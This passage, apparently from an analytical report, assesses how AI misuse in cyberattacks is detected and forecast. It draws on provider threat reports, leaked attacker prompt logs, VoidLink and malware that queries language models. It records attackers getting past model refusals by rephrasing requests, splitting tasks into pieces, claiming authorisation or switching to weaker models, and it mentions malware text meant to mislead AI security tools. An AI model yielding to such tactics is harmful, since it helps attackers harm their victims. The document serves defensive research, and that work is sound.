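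Anthropic's statement is accurate in the sense that there is at least one example each among state spies, criminals and political activists. These examples don't show that most offenders in any of these classes work this way, and the only evidence for activists is one man's case. An Iranian spyware developer in the same report used Claude to write and test his tools, but not to carry out live attacks.

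The method may also have spread less than it appears. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and it considers autonomous attacks notable. After the espionage campaign, it began building systems to detect autonomous attacks early, which would find more of them even if the number of attacks hadn't changed.

It is also unclear which way the method spread, if it spread at all. The extortionist was already using Claude Code inside victims' networks by June 2025, although he directed it more closely than the spies did. Criminals may therefore have been close to the same method before they could read about it. Coding agents were improving for everyone, and at least two of the later groups used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI. Someone could have made Anthropic's prediction from these facts without seeing the espionage campaign.

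The November report came early enough to warn some later victims. The hacktivist began in the spring of 2026, perhaps four to six months after the report appeared. A political party that took the report seriously would have had time to prepare, though nothing in it suggested that political parties were likely targets. There are no start dates for the other groups, and some may have been active before November.

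By 2026, offenders were also stealing AI access keys to pay for their attacks and hide them among a legitimate customer's requests, an important change that the prediction missed. The Russian-speaking criminal tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model through AI suppliers. The November report doesn't mention stolen keys, so an analyst who used the espionage campaign as a template might have overlooked the hacktivist.

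More AI autonomy doesn't reliably mean more harm. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with stolen data, and Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The espionage campaign was a good guide to how some later attackers would work, but it gave little indication of who they would be, when they would act or how much damage they would do.

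### Seven areas of harm

The September 2026 report covers 44 cases: ten of surveillance, nine influence operations, seven of distillation (training one model on another's answers), six cyber operations, six weapons projects, five biology cases and one fraud. That is enough to show patterns in some of these areas.

Surveillance cases show the clearest pattern. Eight of the ten involved Chinese or Iranian actors, and in nearly every case the targets were people whom the same governments had long pursued, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong members and Iranian dissidents. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in an interview cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. An analyst could have named many of the likely victims from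 history alone. A government's past behaviour seems a better basis for a profile than technical skill, which was a weak guide to risk among the banned accounts. The share of Chinese and Iranian cases may be inflated, though, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in either country and looks for users who evade that restriction.

Influence operations produced a lot of content but attracted few readers. Anthropic rated eight of the nine on a six-level scale of public reach, and seven scored three or lower. The eighth, which had a radio station in the Central African Republic, scored higher. OpenAI has found much the same. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that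 OpenAI found 34 of the 36 institute articles it checked were copied, and that the campaign's overall reach was limited.

OpenAI had already concluded in February that the popularity of the accounts posting the material mattered more than the use of AI to write it. A defender can therefore expect the next campaign to struggle unless it has an established outlet. However, early bans may explain some of the failures, and the tactics still change. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an apparently new tactic, in which people posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants encouraged an influencer who criticised the United States.

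The distillation cases involve far more activity. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to the Chinese company Alibaba between May and July 2026, which is enough to see how an offender responds when Anthropic changes its defences. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, gave up on Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because Zhipu's staff thought those had weaker safeguards.

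Similar moves appear in the biology cases. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. The virologists' platform used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a company that tightens the safeguards on its newest model should expect some of the misuse to move to its older models and to its competitors.

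The biology cases can't support much more than that. They cover the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya, bird flu, relatives of smallpox, animal venoms and various toxins. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. Klein said the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Since no known attack followed, there is no outcome to check a prediction against.

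All five cases also involved people evading Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the company cites this as its reason for banning the users in the venom and toxin cases. A scientist with an ordinary account in a permitted country would have been less likely to attract attention. None of the cases involved a novice trying to make a known pathogen, the main danger the classifiers guard against. Anthropic did search 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Regular counts like this would be more useful for forecasting than five striking examples.

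Anthropic has identified weapons software as a category only since its November 2025 report, so its earlier cases gave the public no warning of it. Most of the weapons developers already had expertise and hardware. They used Claude in place of extra software engineers, which suggests that it is better to look for this misuse in existing weapons programmes than among novices.

Anthropic describes five biology cases and only one fraud case, although fraud is among the most common uses of AI on criminal forums and appears repeatedly in OpenAI's reports. The number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is. In the one fraud case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

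### Reasons for publishing, and for caution

Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and that it hopes to help other developers, governments and civil society recognise it. There is some evidence that publishing helps, since OpenAI used one of Anthropic's reports to link an influence operation to people OpenAI had banned the year before.

The companies also have commercial reasons for what they choose to report. Anthropic benefits when readers believe several points in its reports, though all of them may be right. In its November 2025 report, it recommends AI for cyber defence and mentions that its own investigators relied on Claude. In its September 2026 report, it states that none of the misuse involved its most capable models, apart from one distillation case. It also accuses seven competitors of copying Claude and argues that only verified users should get access to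 advanced biological capabilities.

The reports also describe weaknesses that the companies would probably have left out of marketing material. Claude refused to help a Chinese user with a report on suppressing dissent, then complied when he rephrased the request. In a related case, it complied over many sessions. Claude refused nine in ten of the Iranian spyware developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did worse when he split the work into small pieces.

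Outsiders can confirm some of the operations. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of attacking guests through hotel wifi that Anthropic attributes to the Russian espionage group. Such reports show that an attack took place, but rarely how much a language model contributed. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) relies on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent support for the conclusion in its headline.

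The evidence may also become scarcer. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (June 2025) called such reports a "brief window" and expected offenders to be running models on their own machines within a year. That was too early, as the 44 cases of September 2026 show, but some offenders are moving in that direction. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, and the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped his development work on Claude but did not affect the system.

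### Why the forum studies found less

Hughes and colleagues found no major disruption to hacking on criminal forums by July 2026. Anthropic's report from two months later describes lone operators breaking into many organisations at once. Both accounts can be right because they cover different people and use evidence selected in different ways.

Forum researchers try to find out what is typical, so they can miss the exceptional cases that the companies publish. Suppose one offender in 1,000 uses AI agents to carry out break-ins. A random sample of 500 forum users would have about a 60% chance of including none of them. A company with 10,000 offenders among its users would have about ten, which is enough for a report.

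Provider logs also cover people whom the forums miss, such as state spies and rocket engineers, but there is some overlap. Anthropic found a user who had gone on the Russian forum XSS, which Dupont and colleagues also studied, to show off his Claude-based tool for profiling malware victims. The ransomware seller advertised on Dread, where Sundriyal and colleagues searched for posts about AI. Their search would have missed him if his adverts didn't mention that Claude had written his product.

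The difference is partly due to timing. Dupont and colleagues' data ended in July 2025, before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. Most of the autonomous attacks Anthropic describes became known in 2026, which is also when forum users began rapidly adopting Claude.

The forum studies also disagree less with OpenAI's reports. In October 2025, OpenAI found that offenders were adding AI to methods they already used, and it found no evidence that its models had given them new capabilities. Anthropic also says that none of its 2026 cyber cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack, but it emphasizes speed and scale more, and these are harder to judge from a forum post.

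The company reports do seem to conflict with the forum evidence on beginners. Beginners on the forums complained that chatbots were little use to them, but Anthropic describes a ransomware seller who apparently couldn't have written his product without Claude, and North Korean workers who held technical jobs while asking it to explain basic code. These examples show that some unskilled people succeed, but not how many try and fail, because a failed beginner is unlikely to appear in a report on notable cases. Some of the lone operators were also more experienced than they might sound. One member of the Hunan group had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

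An AI company could help settle the question by randomly sampling users who asked for help with malware, including those it didn't consider notable, and reporting how many ended up with a working program.

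## Evidence from attackers' computers and from malware

Investigators outside the AI companies can't sample users' conversations, but attackers sometimes leave copies where others can find them. Coding agents such as Claude Code save a record of each session on the computer where they run, and a careless attacker may store those files on a publicly accessible server. Some malware also contains prompts that it sends to a language model while it runs. If investigators find neither session records nor prompts, they have to look for signs of AI use in the attacker's code or the victim's system records.

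### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Cisco Talos learned from the prompt logs of attackers who used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026). Talos calls the collection a "significant corpus", which gives little idea of how many attackers it covers or how typical they are.

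The logs show some users writing malicious software, some scaling up criminal campaigns, and many others looking for software flaws. In some cases, those looking for flaws wanted to collect bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws. Collecting bounties is normally legal, so some of these people may not have been attackers.

One user built a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency owners. Another used an AI tool and public information about a critical flaw called React2Shell to build a system that scanned 9,180 computers and took passwords and source code from 54 of them. Talos thought this second user, a French speaker, was a novice or intermediate programmer.

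Talos found that skill made a large difference to what people achieved. Novices could produce working malicious tools but couldn't improve them much. Experienced users built sophisticated software and automated the search for unknown flaws. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account of such automation on the forums. Skill was only weakly related to the risk score among Anthropic's banned accounts, but the Talos logs are better evidence on success because they include projects that achieved little.

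The logs also probably underrepresent disciplined groups, because people who leave their files on an open server are presumably less careful than most.

The models' safeguards stopped very little. Most users got past a refusal by claiming they were allowed to do the work. One model objected to helping with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic, but the user had already finished the tools.

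A prompt log can record an attacker's plans before he carries them out, but it helps a victim only if somebody finds it in time. In a case from June 2026, the owners of a hijacked server discovered that an intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex on it and was using them to attack other companies. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* recounts how an acquaintance of the investigators copied the intruder's files, including his prompts and the models' reasoning, before cleaning the server. The owners discovered the intruder during the attacks, too late to protect their own server but early enough to help later targets.

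### VoidLink

In December 2025, the security firm Check Point found unfamiliar malware for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers. *Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 13 January 2026) described the malware as a kit for hidden, long-term access, with 37 plugins for tasks such as stealing passwords and wiping evidence. Check Point attributed the kit to a group of highly skilled developers and had seen no infections.

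A week later, Check Point changed its account of who had made the malware. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that one person had probably directed an AI system that wrote almost all of the code. The developer had used TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. TRAE saved parts of the developer's instructions in helper files. The developer apparently copied these files to a server along with the source code and left them in an open directory.

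According to the files, the developer gave the model some general guidelines and a small existing program, and had it write a detailed plan for three teams that seem to have existed only in the plan. An agent then built the software one stage at a time, following the plan's coding rules and tests. The earliest planning document dates from 27 November 2025. By 4 December, VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code, although the plan had allowed for months of work.

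Check Point tested this explanation by giving the recovered documents to a model in the same coding tool, and the model produced code that resembled VoidLink's. The result supports the idea that one person could have built VoidLink, though the test began with a finished design, which may have been the part that required the most expertise.

In February, Cisco Talos reported that VoidLink, which defenders at first seemed to have caught before anyone used it, had victims from September 2025 to January 2026, mainly technology companies and some financial firms. If that is right, Check Point's public warning came between 105 and 134 days after the first attack. Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that it had seen no evidence of use in September. Talos suggests that the early attacks used version 1.0, while the recovered documents describe version 2.0. Talos also can't rule out that the attacks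 were authorised security tests, in which case there may have been no harm to warn of.

An earlier version would also make the one-week development time less remarkable. Check Point believes the model completely rewrote the starting program, but a developer who already had a version in use would have known what to build and what had gone wrong the first time.

Nothing in the finished malware had revealed the model's role. Talos also found no sign that the attackers used AI during the break-ins, so a victim's records would not have revealed it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) therefore recommends that analysts assume AI involvement by default. This is sensible advice for a company defending its network, but it doesn't help measure misuse, because analysts who assume AI in every case can't tell whether its use is rising.

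### Malware that queries a model

Malware that contacts a model while running is easier to recognise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described five malware families with AI features. Four use a model during an attack. The fifth, FRUITSHELL, only contains text meant to mislead AI security tools. The table adds HONESTCUE and CLOSEDQUORUM, which researchers described later.

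| Malware | What it uses a model for | What researchers knew before its use against victims |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites its code to avoid detection | Google found it in June 2025, unfinished and unable to break into a computer |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Google listed it as a proof of concept; no reported attack |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen, an open-weight model, writes commands that collect documents | Nothing reported; Russian state hackers were already using it when Google identified it in June 2025 |
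| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's own computer search for passwords and keys | Nothing reported; already in use by November 2025 |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini writes code that fetches more malware | Google found it in September 2025; no known attack by February 2026 |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Up to four models vote on what to do next | Talos described it in September 2026; no confirmed attack |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. The Russian group APT28 used it against Ukraine. The malware posed as an image generator. While the victim typed descriptions of pictures, it queried the language model Qwen for Windows commands and ran whatever the model returned. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the main benefit of using the model was that the commands didn't have to be in the malware's code. iTnews' *State-sponsored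 threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* notes that Google didn't confirm whether the method worked reliably.

Google found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, in early June 2025 and PROMPTSTEAL, a working one, the same month. PROMPTFLUX could therefore have given at most a few weeks' warning that working programs would follow, and Google published its report on both five months later.

The warning about HONESTCUE came before any known harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* dates its discovery to September 2025, and ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google believed one person or a small group was testing it. But nobody can calculate a lead time for a program that has not been tied to an attack. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. That may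 have stopped it, or its developer may have lost interest.

This kind of malware needs prompts, an AI service's address and usually an access key, and any of these can reveal it. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a free Talos toolkit that searches for such traces in the technical descriptions of malware samples, without opening the samples. It has up to 24 filters, including one for software that runs a model locally.

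CAIRN led Talos to CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Fetterman (2026) explains in *The Closed Quorum* that the program queries models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google for the next action, counts their votes and carries out the winning action without a human operator. The publicly available copy had dummy access keys, so Talos never saw the whole system work. Posts from 2025 on forums about stolen payment cards helped Talos identify the developer, but an interest in stolen cards gave little reason to expect this program.

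CAIRN is a promising way to catch experiments early. It would probably miss malware like VoidLink, which a model wrote but which runs without one.

### Signs of AI in code and on victims' computers

Investigators sometimes infer AI use from the style of the code. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. The attack script contained textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google was highly confident that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, though it didn't think the model was Gemini.

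Google told the maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack. This is the best example here of a timely warning. However, the warning came from investigating the criminals' plans, and Google could have given it even if a person had written every line of the exploit. The AI traces showed how the criminals had made the exploit, but the criminals could easily have removed them by deleting the comments.

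Evidence from victims' computers is often ambiguous. Activity too fast for a person may come from an intruder's AI agent, but it may also come from an employee's. CraftedSignal's *AI Agents Mimic Adversarial Behavior, Triggering Security Detections* (2026) summarises research by Sophos in which ordinary coding agents set off alarms designed to detect attackers, for example by reading stored passwords. Malware such as QUIETVAULT makes intruders even harder to distinguish from employees because it uses AI tools that the victim has already installed. Red Canary reports the first attempts to use victims' AI tools this way in attacks on npm, a service programmers use to share code.

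Incident responders can still identify some autonomous attacks. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found one AI agent exploiting software flaws without human input. Vendors had already fixed those flaws, so customers who had installed the updates would have been safe without any forecast about AI.

### What AI companies' logs miss

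An AI company's logs are more detailed than any of this evidence, but they don't cover models that attackers run on their own computers. Attackers who use an open-weight model can still be monitored if another company hosts it. The malware PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen, an open-weight model, through the hosting company Hugging Face, which may have had records that Qwen's developer lacked.

Attackers also use stolen access to hide their identity, as in Anthropic's 2026 cases. Google suspects that PROMPTSTEAL used stolen access tokens, and some of the attackers in the Talos logs appeared to use stolen corporate accounts. Google's May report also describes services that resell anonymous access to premium models and software that opens new accounts automatically. The model's provider then sees the reseller, or a stream of short-lived accounts, instead of a person with a history.

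Some supposedly private AI systems send some of their users' requests to companies that can monitor them. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers promoted as a custom-built AI for criminals, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

Attackers can also divide the work among several companies' models, for example by using one to map a network, another to repair a script and a third to sort the stolen files. Each company would receive a request that an ordinary IT worker might make, and none would have the whole attack in its logs. CLOSEDQUORUM also uses models from several companies, but it asks them all for a vote. If one company blocked the program's key, the program could continue with the remaining models.

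### Whether investigators will see less in future

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, published in June 2026 by the newsletter Attack Surface AI, argues that defenders could lose much of their view of AI-assisted attacks within a few years. It assesses whether each of six sources of evidence will last.

| Source | What defenders learn from it | Why it may become less useful |
|---|---|---|
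| Tests of hacking ability | How well models perform set tasks | Models soon solve the hardest tests, and developers may withhold results |
| Defenders' use of AI to find flaws | What attackers could probably do with the same models | Companies choose what to publish, often for commercial reasons |
| Free AI hacking tools | Which methods are open to anyone | Developers may sell or withhold new tools, and models may write their own |
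| Criminal forums | What offenders want, buy and think of AI | Users may move to private channels, and skilled attackers rarely post |
| Investigations of attacks | Whether and how an attacker used AI | Attackers and models may get better at hiding it, and victims report few attacks |
| AI companies' logs | Exactly what attackers asked for | Attackers may switch to private models or divide their work |

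The article's author is more hopeful about tracking what models can do than about tracking how attackers use them. The argument about attackers' use rests largely on the logs. According to the article, attackers could leave commercial services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too strict, or if most attacks no longer need the best models.

So far, the known cases mostly involve commercial services. The Talos logs came mainly from closed models, VoidLink's developer paid for a commercial tool, and PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE both relied on Gemini. Check Point's digest gives some reasons. Forum users said a good private setup costs $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of attack tools said running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive". In a comparison published with RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool, commercial models cost about three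 cents per flaw and reliably produced exploit code that compiled, while local models' code was often broken.

These reasons may not last long. The digest covers early 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, attackers with the necessary hardware should be able to run models as good as early 2026's commercial ones by early 2027. An attacker who was satisfied with a commercial model in January 2026 could then switch to an open-weight model that matches it, even if newer commercial models are better.

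The known cases are also a biased sample, because investigators find commercial use more easily. Suppose 60 attackers use AI through commercial services and 40 run it on private machines, and investigators discover 30% of the commercial users and 5% of the private ones. Commercial services then account for 18 of the 20 known cases, or 90%. If 40 of the commercial users switch to private machines, investigators find 6 commercial cases and 4 private ones, so most known cases are still commercial even though only a fifth of the attackers use commercial services. The number of known cases also halves, without any fall in misuse.

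The forum complaints and the RAPTOR comparison are more convincing than the cases because neither depends on catching an attacker. Together with the cases, they make it likely that commercial models were still the better choice for most attackers in early 2026. They don't show how many skilled attackers had already stopped using those models.

Better safeguards could speed up the move away from commercial models. The attackers in the Talos logs had little reason to leave these models, which usually did what they asked. One attacker did switch to an uncensored model after a refusal, and the uncensored model completed the task. A company that refuses more requests may prevent some harm but lose the ability to monitor the people it refuses. In Anthropic's cases, some of the people who were refused moved to other commercial models, where another company could still have monitored them.

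Heavier use of AI may also create new evidence. Check Point could reconstruct VoidLink's development in detail because the model had written thorough, dated documents. An Iranian state group gave Gemini a script containing its control server's address and encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. Attackers who run a coding agent with a private model may still leave prompt logs on their computers, so the kind of evidence Talos collected could remain available even if attackers stop using commercial services. Collecting it would still depend on attackers making mistakes, which models could help them avoid.

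A more dependable approach is to set up honeypots, decoy computers that record what attackers do to them. Attack Surface AI recommends them for studying attacks by AI agents, and Biasini suggests that companies use them to trap agents. They would work whichever model the attacker used and wherever it ran. Like the sensors behind EPSS, they could produce regular counts if researchers learn to tell an agent from an ordinary automated script. They would not warn of an attack on a carefully chosen target, because that attacker would have no reason to touch the decoy.

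## Intelligence requirements, threat models and capability tests

Honeypots, prompt logs and case reports record attacks that somebody has already tried. A company preparing to release a new model has no such record for it, because nobody outside the company has used it yet. The company can still ask precise questions about what offenders are likely to do, decide what evidence would answer them, and test whether the model could help offenders do it.

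### Writing a requirement

An intelligence requirement is useful only if analysts can tell when they have answered it. Suppose an AI company's head of safeguards asks, in December 2026, "Will criminals hand live network intrusion to AI agents within six months?" Some already have. Anthropic reported in September that ShinyHunters affiliates had used agents to copy login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations. She probably wants to know whether this will become common enough to justify new restrictions, so the analysts should agree on the wording with her before they collect anything.

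They might agree on these definitions:

- "Criminals" are people who attack for money, which leaves out state spies and activists.
- "Live network intrusion" means moving between computers, collecting passwords or copying data inside the network of an organisation that hasn't agreed to a test.
- "Hand to an AI agent" means that the agent chooses and carries out the steps, and a person steps in at most six times per attack. That would cover an attack run like the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025.
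- "Within six months" means by 31 May 2027.

The analysts also need to know what the person asking will do with the answer. Suppose she is deciding whether to let unverified customers leave the company's coding agent running unattended on remote computers. If no answer would change her decision, the analysts should work on something else.

The analysts then list signs they could observe, where they would look, and what they would miss.

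| Sign | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| More criminals use agents inside victims' networks | The company's logs | Private models, rival companies' models, stolen access keys |
| Attackers' session records show long stretches without human input | Files left on open servers | Careful attackers don't leave them |
| Investigators find agents at work in criminal break-ins | Incident response firms | Few victims report attacks, and employees' own agents look similar |
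| Sellers offer intrusion agents that work | Test purchases on forums | Skilled groups may not sell theirs |
| Open-weight models complete whole intrusions in tests | Capability tests | Ability doesn't show use |

The analysts need a baseline to set a threshold. Lateral movement is a reasonable start, since 54 of Anthropic's 832 banned accounts (6.5%) used AI for it. Guru and colleagues also report that fewer than 12 used AI for remote services such as SSH, a standard way of logging in to another computer. These figures include spies and people who only asked for advice, so the company would have to recount its own cases using the agreed definitions.

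Suppose the recount also gives 6.5%, and the company examines 416 accounts in six months, half of Anthropic's yearly number. It would expect to find about 27 criminals using agents this way. If it found 33, chance could easily explain the difference. Chance would almost never produce 54, or 13%, but better detection could. The threshold therefore also needs evidence from outside the company, such as ten criminal intrusions by agents that at least two incident response firms have confirmed.

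Because the two measures may disagree, she should decide in advance how she would respond. If both rise, she would restrict unattended use to verified customers. If confirmed intrusions rise while the company's figure stays flat, criminals are probably using other models, and restricting this agent would prevent little. If only the company's figure rises, she should first check whether the company's detection has improved.

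All the numbers except Anthropic's are invented, and another company might reasonably choose different ones. The exact values matter less than choosing them before the evidence arrives, because otherwise the company could use almost any result to justify what it already wanted to do.

### Signposts of change

The requirement above concerns a method that criminals already use. For threats further off, analysts can use "signposts of change", an intelligence technique that, like INSA's approach to warning, starts from imagined scenarios and the signs each would produce.

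TNO, a Dutch research organisation, applied the method to language models in 2024 with the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to NCSC's *The future of cyber attacks with Large Language Models*, the researchers reviewed the literature to see which ATT&CK techniques language models could assist. They used the results to write scenarios for the next three to five years, separating changes to existing threats from fundamentally new ones.

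One of their signs that attackers are using language models to automate exploitation was a change in command-and-control traffic, the messages between a hacked computer and the attacker's server. The PROMPTSTEAL malware produced something similar. It requested its commands from a model hosted by Hugging Face, so a defender could have noticed a program posing as an image generator asking an AI service for Windows commands. However, PROMPTSTEAL used the model to collect documents rather than to break in, so it doesn't quite match the scenario.

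Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, lists six trends that the researchers expected attackers to exploit. The cases described so far allow a rough check.

| Expected trend | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Imitation and personalised messages for large-scale phishing and deception | Clear: AI personas on dating apps deceived at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Malicious code and tools made by people without technical knowledge | Mixed: a ransomware seller apparently depended on Claude, but most beginners on forums got little from chatbots |
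| Use of information stored in a model to influence decisions | No clear case |
| Automated exploitation of software flaws | Clear: the espionage campaign of September 2025 |
| Finding flaws in code, logs and configuration files | Clear: criminals very probably used a model to find the flaw that Google reported in May 2026 |
| Misleading or harmful input to less advanced models | Partial: FRUITSHELL carries text meant to mislead AI security tools |

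This record is weaker than it looks because two of the trends had started before 2024. WormGPT's seller was offering help with phishing in 2023, and users of the less professional forums were already sharing malware they had generated. The two trends about software flaws are better evidence of foresight, because the clear cases came one to two years later. But the list gives no dates or amounts, so a single case is enough to make a trend look right. The researchers worried most about phishing, which was about equally common among Anthropic's highest- and lowest-risk accounts.

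A sign is most informative if it would rarely appear unless the scenario were coming true. Suppose analysts give a scenario a 30% chance. If a sign has a 90% chance of appearing in that scenario and a 60% chance otherwise, seeing it raises their estimate only to 39%. If another sign has a 60% chance of appearing in the scenario and a 5% chance otherwise, seeing it raises the estimate to 84%. More talk about AI on forums is like the first sign, while a criminal intrusion agent that works when an analyst buys and tests it is closer to the second.

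### Threat models and their attackers

A threat model describes who might attack, how they would do it and what harm would follow. All member companies of the Frontier Model Forum have published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how to model those threats.

The process usually starts with the worst outcomes. A company might study a destructive attack such as NotPetya, then write a scenario that specifies the attacker, the flaw, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The company then looks for the steps that hold the attacker back and tests its model on them. If a ransomware gang can't turn published flaws into working exploits, for example, the company tests whether its model can. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to state their assumptions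 about attackers' skills, tools and resources, and to update them as real cases come in.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions, and the companies' published thresholds differ in whom they have in mind:

| Company and threshold | Attacker | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with roughly undergraduate knowledge | Help find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
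| Microsoft, "High" | Low to medium skill | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI, "High" | Not specified | Automate whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Meta, "Cyber 1" | Not specified | Break into a well-protected company network automatically |

Suppose a model lets an expert run ten break-ins at once but doesn't help a student get past the first step. OpenAI might rate it High and Amazon might place it below its threshold, even if both companies saw the same test results.

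Most of the frameworks focus on people with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally cover highly skilled, well-funded groups only briefly, although Microsoft's "Critical" level mentions expert attackers. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The 2025 espionage campaign does not fit that reasoning well, because a state-sponsored group had a model do most of the work. Most of the weapons developers Anthropic caught were also experts before they used the model. A threat model built around novices would have drawn attention away from both groups.

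Putting numbers on a threat model makes its assumptions easier to challenge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* first uses threat intelligence, historical cases and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. It represents the result as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, and then uses scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to help estimate how AI changes those probabilities.

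A much simpler invented model shows why the number of offenders matters so much. Yearly damage is the number of offenders multiplied by the attempts per offender, the chance of success and the damage per success. With 50 offenders, four attempts each, a 10% chance of success and $1 million per success, damage is $20 million a year. If a language model doubles the chance of success, it adds another $20 million. With 500 offenders, it adds $200 million. A capability test may help estimate the chance of success, but it doesn't measure the number of offenders, which experts disagree about most.

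### Choosing tests from observed misuse

Past misuse can at least suggest which abilities to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Its sources include Google's records of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, investigations by Mandiant, and a public database of major cyber incidents.

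From this material, the Google DeepMind researchers chose seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (attacking databases through websites), cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in web pages) and the use of unknown flaws. They then used Mandiant's attack timelines and experts' cost estimates for historical cases to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise.

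Suppose an attack takes 100 days of skilled work, including 10 researching the target and 60 developing an exploit. A model that halves the research time saves 5 days, while one that halves the development time saves 30. A company that tested only what offenders most often asked for might focus on target research and miss exploit development.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges that covered these bottlenecks. In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a computer system or completing a similar task, and it could issue at most 30 commands. It solved 11:

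| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Basic check that the model follows instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

The model did best at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40%, followed by malware development at 30%. Its success rate was 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies or repeated small variations of something that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that current AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at greater scale, and that existing tests focused too much on exploitation and too little on evasion and staying hidden.

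The emphasis on evasion was sound, since 84% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude for some form of defence evasion over the following year, more than for any other tactic. But this is weak evidence of foresight, because offenders were already asking Gemini for help with evasion in the data that Rodriguez and colleagues started from.

The low score for exploitation went out of date much sooner. Within about six months, the Chinese espionage group was using Claude to find flaws, write exploit code and test it. Rodriguez and colleagues had said only that the model they tested lacked such abilities, which was not a forecast for AI in general, and they warned that the tests would need repeating.

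Tests based on observed attempts also inherit the bias in how those attempts were collected. Groups that used other companies' models, or that Google had failed to identify, had less influence on what Rodriguez and colleagues measured. Google later based its cost estimates partly on past attacks that did not involve AI. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, and one or two experts estimated the cost of each phase and how much of it AI could automate. This method does not depend on who uses Gemini, but one or two people's estimates could be badly wrong.

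### Newer models and release to defenders first

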